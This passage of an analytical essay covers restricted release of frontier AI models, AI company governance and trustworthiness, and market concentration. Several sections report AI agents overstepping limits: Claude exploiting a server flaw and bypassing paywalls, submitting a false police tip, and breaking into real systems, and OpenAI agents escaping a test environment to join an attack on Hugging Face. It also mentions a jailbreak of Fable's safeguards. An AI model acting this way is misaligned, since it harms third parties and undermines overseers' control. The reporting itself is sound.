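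The few chosen organisations included possible rivals and independent researchers. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that talk of safety is a cover for monopoly. Some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also protested.

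Following the protest, Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make these safeguards visible, but not to remove them. The episode complicates the case for relying on trusted companies. Anthropic disclosed the policy and corrected it quickly, but it had also used a safety mechanism to give customers worse answers without their knowledge, in the one field where they might compete with it.

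### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June Amazon warned senior White House officials of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in Fable. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and also sold Mythos through its cloud service. The government responded with the export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban on foreign nationals applied even to people inside the United States and to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disputed the order but complied.

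On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to "certain trusted partners", while Fable, the less dangerous version, stayed blocked, according to Fortune (2026). This order makes sense if the worry was who might use the model, since the Mythos partners had been through checks and the public had not. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which did not help hospitals or power companies abroad. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and Fable returned the next day.

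Anthropic had planned to decide who could use its strongest models, but it ended up needing the government's permission. The Stimson Center notes that the government's order came after a public clash over military use of Claude, and the timing raised the suspicion that officials were using a safety measure to discipline the company. The order also showed foreign customers that the US government could cut off their access.

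OpenAI restricted its next model at the government's request, without waiting for an order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies and aimed for a broad release within weeks. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but it seems hard for a company to refuse such a request freely two weeks after officials had forced a rival's models offline. OpenAI also said that this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default (Quartz, 2026).

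Anthropic picked the users of its restricted model in Glasswing, while officials approved the users of GPT-5.6. In both cases, excluded organisations had no published standard that they could try to meet.

### One model, two levels of access

By the autumn, restricted release had become routine. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

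On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price in April.

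This is fairer than Glasswing, because a small security firm can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, and will pay the same price as everyone else. It also lets most people use most of the model's abilities. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and by default it keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

Anthropic has more to guard with each new model. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the more widely sold Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Mythos 5.1, which had been available only to vetted organisations since September, scored 78%. An ability that justified special restrictions in one model soon appears in ordinary ones, and preventing its misuse then depends on their safeguards.

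### Withholding a discovery instead of a model

In July Anthropic had published two advances in breaking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

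In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

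Secrecy is easier to justify for an attack like this than for a model. Anyone who learns how the attack works can pass it on, and no single supplier can fix the mathematics, so the affected methods have to be replaced across the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

The public, however, has to take the word of two companies and a government that it is in no immediate danger. Partial disclosure had already gone badly in the days before the statement. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private reports from AI companies, but the same day it joined other agencies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious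 the problem was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged.

Secrecy may not last long either. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could too, and according to the statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research. As with Mythos, withholding the discovery makes sense mainly if people use the delay to upgrade.

### How much time did restriction buy?

The answer depends on whose access one counts.

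| Event | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in AISI's tests | 16 days |
| Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level | About 6½ months |

GPT-5.5 shows how little control one company has over the timing, although the newer version of Mythos outperformed it in May. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came next. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American AI institutes, found it significantly below the latest frontier models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 still completed a simulated network attack and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack.

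The restriction clearly gave chosen partners nine weeks of exclusive access to Mythos. It may also have delayed attackers from running something similar on their own machines by up to six and a half months, but not all of that delay was due to the restriction. Chinese developers needed time to build their models anyway, although public access to Mythos in April would probably have helped them distil it sooner. The later months also depended on Fable's safeguards, which someone got round within three days. A fair estimate of the delay is two to six months, with the longer figure applying to attackers who had neither a working jailbreak nor the skill to direct weaker models.

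Even two months helped large companies, because they had staff who could repair their own code. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it found in Firefox while testing Mythos. Many open-source maintainers had nobody to spare and received reports faster than they could deal with them. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits for its model as in donations to open-source security, although it said the shortage was of people to check and repair flaws. A longer restriction would have helped these maintainers only if someone had also paid for the repairs.

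## How can anyone tell whether an AI company deserves the trust?

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, kept most details of the flaws to itself and set the terms for later versions. People who accepted this were relying on the company's integrity. Leaving powerful AI to a few trusted companies would extend that reliance much further, so the evidence of integrity available to outsiders matters.

People can judge an AI company by whether it keeps its promises even after they start to hurt its business, whether outsiders can check what it says about itself, and whether its good conduct would survive a new leader, new owners or financial pressure.

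Keeping a promise is stronger evidence of integrity when it requires more sacrifice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to have integrity as not. If the promise requires little sacrifice, so that 99% of companies with integrity would keep it and 90% of the others would too, keeping it raises the observer's confidence only from 50% to 52%. If it requires a large sacrifice, so that 90% of companies with integrity would keep it but only 30% of the others would, keeping it raises confidence to 75% and breaking it lowers confidence to about 13%.

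### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A duty to balance all three leaves directors a lot of freedom, so it matters who chooses them.

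Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors. The trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and a committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety.

| Body | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No authority over strategy or daily management |
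| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes, enough to elect the other three directors | Lose this power once fewer than three founders have remained in their group for 90 days |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes all the company's directors | Nearly all its members also sit on the company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can demand safety measures or halt a model's release | Part-time members with no known staff of their own |

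*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Trust's trustees appoint one another by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. This protects them from investors, but it also means the public cannot remove them. The trustees don't approve individual decisions about Claude. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

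*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would start by choosing one of Anthropic's five directors. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to Anthropic. By 7 October one of their four seats was empty, which left three Trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive breaking ties. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives these details and adds that the agreement governing the Trust was not public.

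Anthropic also planned to give employees special shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust could much more easily restrain a chief executive who had lost the staff's support.

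In a published safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities and states what it will do if a model develops them, but the company can usually rewrite the framework. Whistleblower protection shields employees who report a danger from retaliation, but doesn't let them stop a release. This protection also depends on how the company treats critics in practice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Meta's written policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company.

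### What happened to the expensive promises?

Several companies had made the most demanding promise in these frameworks, which was to pause on their own if a model came too close to a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some made them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic backed away from its pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

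The companies weakened their promises to pause as their models came close to the danger line. This counts against them, because such a promise requires little sacrifice while models are far from that line. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Her criticism is too harsh, because Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for nine weeks when it could have sold it widely.

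OpenAI has accepted delays too. Its safety committee twice formally asked for a model to be held back, according to court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. The testimony is quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The company also paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached a "critical" level of hacking ability. So the leading companies have accepted limited delays, but they no longer promise to stop for as long as safety requires even if their rivals don't.

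Not For Private Gain also found promises that OpenAI had neglected. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, contained no safeguards for models at the critical level because the company intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI classed Astra as critical in hacking without having added them. It promised an update on 18 August and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

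In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise the company for breaking it, but its promises are weaker than those in the older framework, which OpenAI can drop on its own. The new document largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older framework commits the company to working with outside testers.

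### The clash over military use

Anthropic's strongest evidence of integrity comes from its 2026 dispute with the US government. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Few companies would refuse such a customer, because the government can regulate them as well as buy from them.

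Anthropic could not check how the military used Claude under the limits that remained. Journalists later asked Dario Amodei, its chief executive, about the company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements".

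The red lines had also moved between 2024 and 2026, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned earlier bans on military use. Anthropic's refusal therefore shows that it would accept losses to defend the limits it had at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the limits it will have in a few years. OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to reveal whether its safety committee reviewed the terms.

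### What outsiders learned, and when

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the harm as minimal and omits the organisations' names, partly at their request.

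On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The small model was generating and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

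For the first 72 of the 81 days, Anthropic did not know what its model had done. It found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's honesty but not about its control over its models.

The police learned about the tip from Anthropic, which also disclosed Fable's hidden limits. Such disclosures make it hard to compare companies, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

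Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover what an internal review missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, it noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

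In OpenAI's worst incident, in July, about 700 of its AI agents found a way out of a test environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Outsiders still do not know whether anyone told the safety committee about earlier escapes.

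### New leaders, new owners and more bills

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still dispute why the board fired him. Whoever was right, the board's legal power to remove him was not enough without the support of staff and investors.

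The next test was a change of ownership. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and secured changes. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the new public benefit corporation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that directors also may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

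OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the company's restructuring produced the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the restructuring a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter on paper than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's directors may weigh profit against the public benefit.

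OpenAI has been slow to carry out some of this. The agreements gave it a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. After ten months it had not done so, and had instead added two people to both boards. Both run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. The attorneys general have less influence now that the restructuring is complete and OpenAI no longer needs them not to object.

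The test of whether Anthropic deserves trust is financial. It became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders would keep their majority of the votes, and that each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. New shareholders who want faster growth therefore cannot outvote the founders to replace the board.

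Shareholders can still sell their shares, and suppliers still expect payment. Zinner estimates that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sales, but its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. A long pause would now be far harder to afford than when Anthropic first promised one. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic is telling investors that it will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research.

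If enough founders leave, their special share will disappear and the Trust's choice of directors will matter more. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. OpenAI reportedly plans its own stock market listing for 2027 or sooner. By September it had not confirmed that its safety committee would keep its powers after the listing.

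### Independent ratings

The best-known independent rating is the *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators until 3 June. It used public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

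| Company | Overall | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

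No company earned better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans and research for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Supporters of restriction worry most about this kind of catastrophe.

The ranking is more reliable than the grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Companies also score higher if they disclose more, including by answering the institute's own survey. The index appeared before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face or the false police tip.

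### "Better us than someone careless"

Anthropic has long told its critics that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part, so careful companies should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to careless ones. A careful company there can do safety research on the strongest models, show rivals that safeguards are compatible with profit, and speak to governments with authority. The ratings give this some support, since the three companies with the best models in late 2026 also have the three highest scores, while xAI and Mistral do much worse.

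The argument also explains the weaker pause pledges. If a careful company stops and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace. But in Gan's model of the race, one lab's restraint still lowers the risk somewhat. A careful company that joins the race may also make its rivals hurry.

More seriously, a company can use this argument to excuse almost any broken promise. If it must stay at the frontier to be useful for safety, every expensive precaution threatens its usefulness. The argument can be tested only if the company says in advance when it would stop. OpenAI's charter once came close to doing this by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that was about to build artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this promise.

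The chief executives themselves are uneasy about their position. When an interviewer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said that no one had. He added that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that people should not trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, but he returned to the job after four days.

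### Who certifies the trustworthy?

Someone would have to turn this evidence into a list of approved companies. The companies could vouch for themselves, as they did at the White House in September 2026, when their leaders signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for self-policing. ABC News reported that he described it as "morally binding", which suggests that no court would enforce it. Private raters are more independent, but they mainly see what companies choose to show them.

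A government can demand documents and impose penalties, but it has its own interests. The US government wanted fewer limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence that the company keeps promises that hurt its business. Officials choosing which companies to trust could treat that refusal as disloyalty and reward a more obedient rival. The two attorneys general are a better example of oversight because they set specific conditions that anyone can check, such as a deadline for appointing a director.

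Whoever decides which companies to trust will sometimes be wrong. If each approval has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three approved companies does not deserve the trust. Mandatory testing could catch dangerous models, but it reveals less about what a company's leaders will do under pressure.

Wrongly excluding a careful company wastes its talent and weakens competition, but wrongly approving a careless one is worse. That mistake may also take longer to discover, because few outsiders can examine the company's strongest models. Once it was discovered, a government could cut off the company's customers within a day, as happened with Fable, but the company would still have the model and the staff who built it. Officials would also have a reason to hesitate, because hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would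 lose it at once.

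## How does a lead in AI become a lasting hold on the market?

A lead in AI is entrenched when rivals, customers and governments can no longer correct it. A company with the best model is not entrenched if its customers can leave within a month when it raises prices or lets quality slip. A company is harder for a rival to replace when customers depend on its model.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that developers of large models compete fiercely but that several forces could end this competition, mainly the cost of keeping up.

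### How many frontier companies can the market pay for?

Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do, while each extra answer costs little. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs over more customers than its rivals can. It can also enter many markets at once by adapting the same model to coding, copy-editing and health advice.

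Suppose the industry earns a yearly margin M, which is its revenue minus the cost of running the models, and each company must spend F a year to stay at the frontier. If n companies share the margin equally, each gets M/n, which covers F only if n is at most M/F. If M were $100 billion and F were $10 billion, both invented figures, at most ten companies could survive.

Ten companies are too many, because competition on price shrinks M. In the textbook Cournot model, companies choose how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. In that case, n companies together earn 4n/(n + 1)² of what a monopolist would. The table uses $100 billion as the monopolist's margin and $10 billion as F.

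| Companies | Margin for all | Margin for each | Left after paying F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100bn | $100bn | $90bn |
| 3 | $75bn | $25bn | $15bn |
| 5 | $56bn | $11bn | $1bn |
| 6 | $49bn | $8bn | –$2bn |

Price competition lowers the count from ten to five. If F doubles to $20 billion, only three survive.

The number of companies can fall further if their products are nearly identical. In Bertrand competition, companies undercut each other until the price only covers running costs. Two equal companies then have no margin with which to pay F, so at most one lasts. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition. By their figures, users would prefer the top model to the runner-up only about 55% of the time, and many observers believed that prices barely covered running costs.

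Several companies survived anyway, because investors paid for F in the hope of later profits. Many online platforms also lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few of them with monopoly profits. Low prices during a race are therefore weak evidence that prices will stay low afterwards.

Growth can raise or lower the number of companies the market can support. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems grew about threefold a year. If F tripled each year while M only doubled, M/F would fall from ten to just under three in three years. But at least one company has recently grown much faster than that. Anthropic expected its annualised revenue to rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion by the end of June 2026, according to 龙's article *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发* on a Chinese financial news site. Revenue is not margin, but a market growing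 at close to that pace could support more companies.

### Chips and cloud deals

Even a newcomer with enough money has to get chips from a small number of suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman report in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the equipment for printing the smallest chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of those chips. When they wrote, Nvidia designed an estimated 80 to 95% of the graphics chips used for AI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

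Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the capacity a newcomer needs to match the largest site more than triples each year. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that rich companies can reserve chips years in advance. He also describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and their payments buy more compute.

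Epoch AI estimates that the frontier start-ups OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Much of the rest probably belongs to large technology companies, which often train their own models or have invested in a start-up that does.

Investments by cloud providers have tied AI developers to them. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. The money at first increased competition among frontier developers, since neither start-up could have paid to train its models alone. But it also gave cloud companies power over developers that they compete with. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was building its own models, could use OpenAI's dependence to stifle it. OpenAI has since won the right to buy computing elsewhere, so a strong enough developer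 can reduce its dependence on a cloud provider.

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published their findings a year later. The cloud companies had received stakes in the developers and rights to share their revenue. Some had also gained rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, and costly for a developer to change clouds. The deals could also give cloud companies sensitive information about a developer's technology and business. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

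In 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for the market, including access to data and computing power and a mix of open and closed models. In its 2024 update, which Korinek and Vipra summarise, the authority warned that companies could restrict access to critical inputs and that partnerships could extend the dominance of existing giants. It also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but concluded that none qualified for a merger investigation.

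A large company can also remove a rival without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that these start-ups gave up partly because they saw that the market would support fewer and fewer developers. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI made it harder for its rivals to raise money by insisting that investors agree not to back them.

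### Why customers stay

Network effects, which helped to entrench social media companies, are weak for AI models, because a chatbot barely improves for one person when a friend starts using it. Companies learn from their users' conversations, but these are not the main source of improvement in their models. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can favour a company that is behind, if the benefit of more data shrinks quickly enough.

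Habit seems to matter more than a technical lead in keeping a hold on the market. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including those Microsoft sold, accounted for 69% of the generative AI market. Less than a year later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue.

Businesses have stronger reasons to stay, because they adapt their data, working methods, security procedures and staff training to one supplier. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on a model, and switching to another would cost $300,000. A rival that is 20% cheaper would save it $200,000 a year, so switching would pay for itself after 18 months. If the rival's advantage lasts only seven weeks, the typical time at the top of Epoch AI's index, the customer would save only about $27,000, so it should stay. Rapid changes of leader can therefore help a supplier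 keep its customers, provided it is never far behind.

Software that sends each request to the most suitable model could remove much of this cost. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for a company with an interest in routing, argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that such "routers" would also help small, specialised models find customers. Routing suits separate questions better than long projects, in which an AI agent has learned how a customer's systems work.

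Companies can also use contracts to stop customers from becoming rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have for years forbidden customers to use their services to develop competing models. This serves safety by discouraging distillation, but it also closes off one of the cheapest ways to catch up. The ban probably works best against start-ups in America and Europe, which need to reassure investors and fear lawsuits. It did little to stop the Chinese labs that used deceptive accounts, so it may protect the leaders only from competitors that comply.

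Early access to a model can extend a lead in AI into other markets. Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley had access to GPT-4 before their competitors did, and CrowdStrike similarly had access to Mythos before its competitors.

### AI that speeds up its maker's research

The most worrying mechanism is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with a better internal model can use it to develop the next one faster, which widens the lab's lead and speeds up development of the model after that. Unless further progress becomes too difficult, the leader could eventually dominate the market.

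AI is changing how the labs work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research quality, so an assessment by the outside evaluator METR is more useful. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

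Whether faster progress widens a lead depends on how fast rivals are moving. Suppose a leader is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace. If it doubles its speed and its rival does not, it will be 18 months ahead after a year. If both double their speed, the lead will stay the same size, but the rival will be able to cover that distance in three months.

Anthropic appears to have better models than the ones it sells. In December 2026 it published charts that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, so the charts are better evidence of a gap between the leading labs and everyone else than of a gap between the two labs.

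Secrecy helps preserve a lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions may be sensible for safety, but they also keep rivals from learning how Anthropic got ahead.

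A less alarming explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic benefited late from a method that OpenAI had used first. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If Anthropic was following OpenAI, its rise shows how a company can catch up. METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, although METR offers other explanations for the difference. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

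The feedback loop is real enough to take seriously, but it has not yet given any company a runaway lead. OpenAI progressed faster than its rivals for about a year and still lost first place.

### Leaders change and prices fall

In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed the top four labs, in order, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Two years later Anthropic was first, with OpenAI and Google close behind. The 2024 lead had not lasted, but no newcomer had joined the top three, and xAI, the youngest of the four, had slipped back. xAI had once been the best example of an open market, because it reached the top three only 17 months after its founding. Its later record suggests that a new company with enough money can reach the frontier more easily than it can stay there.

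Ryan Baasch, the White House official who counted five frontier labs, told an antitrust event in March 2026 that enforcers should be wary of intervening in such a competitive market, Bloomberg Law reports. He was right that customers had a choice at the time. But the number of labs today does not show how many could survive without investors' money. Even without predicting a monopoly, he could have asked whether all five could cover their costs.

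Prices give customers more reassurance. Less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%, and the price of Anthropic's Mythos line fell by 68% between April and November 2026. Companies behind the leader help push prices down. The think tank CNAS estimated in an older forecast that the cost of training a model of any given ability falls to about 0.1% of the original within five years, a drop of about three-quarters each year.

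More companies can then reach what used to be the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. This should keep translation and routine coding cheap. It helps less when customers need the best model available, for example to find software flaws before an attacker does.

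### Is the barrier money or research skill?

If money keeps newcomers out, only rich companies and governments can challenge the leaders, but if skill matters more, a small team with good ideas might do it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides new evidence on this. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

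A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, which many large companies could afford. This estimate assumes that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, so the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic's contracts, by contrast, require it to pay about $70.7 billion in a single year. Most of the cost of staying at the frontier must therefore lie outside the final training run, in experiments, salaries and the computers that serve customers.

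The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that they may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the strongest model could still be much more expensive to train than the typical one.

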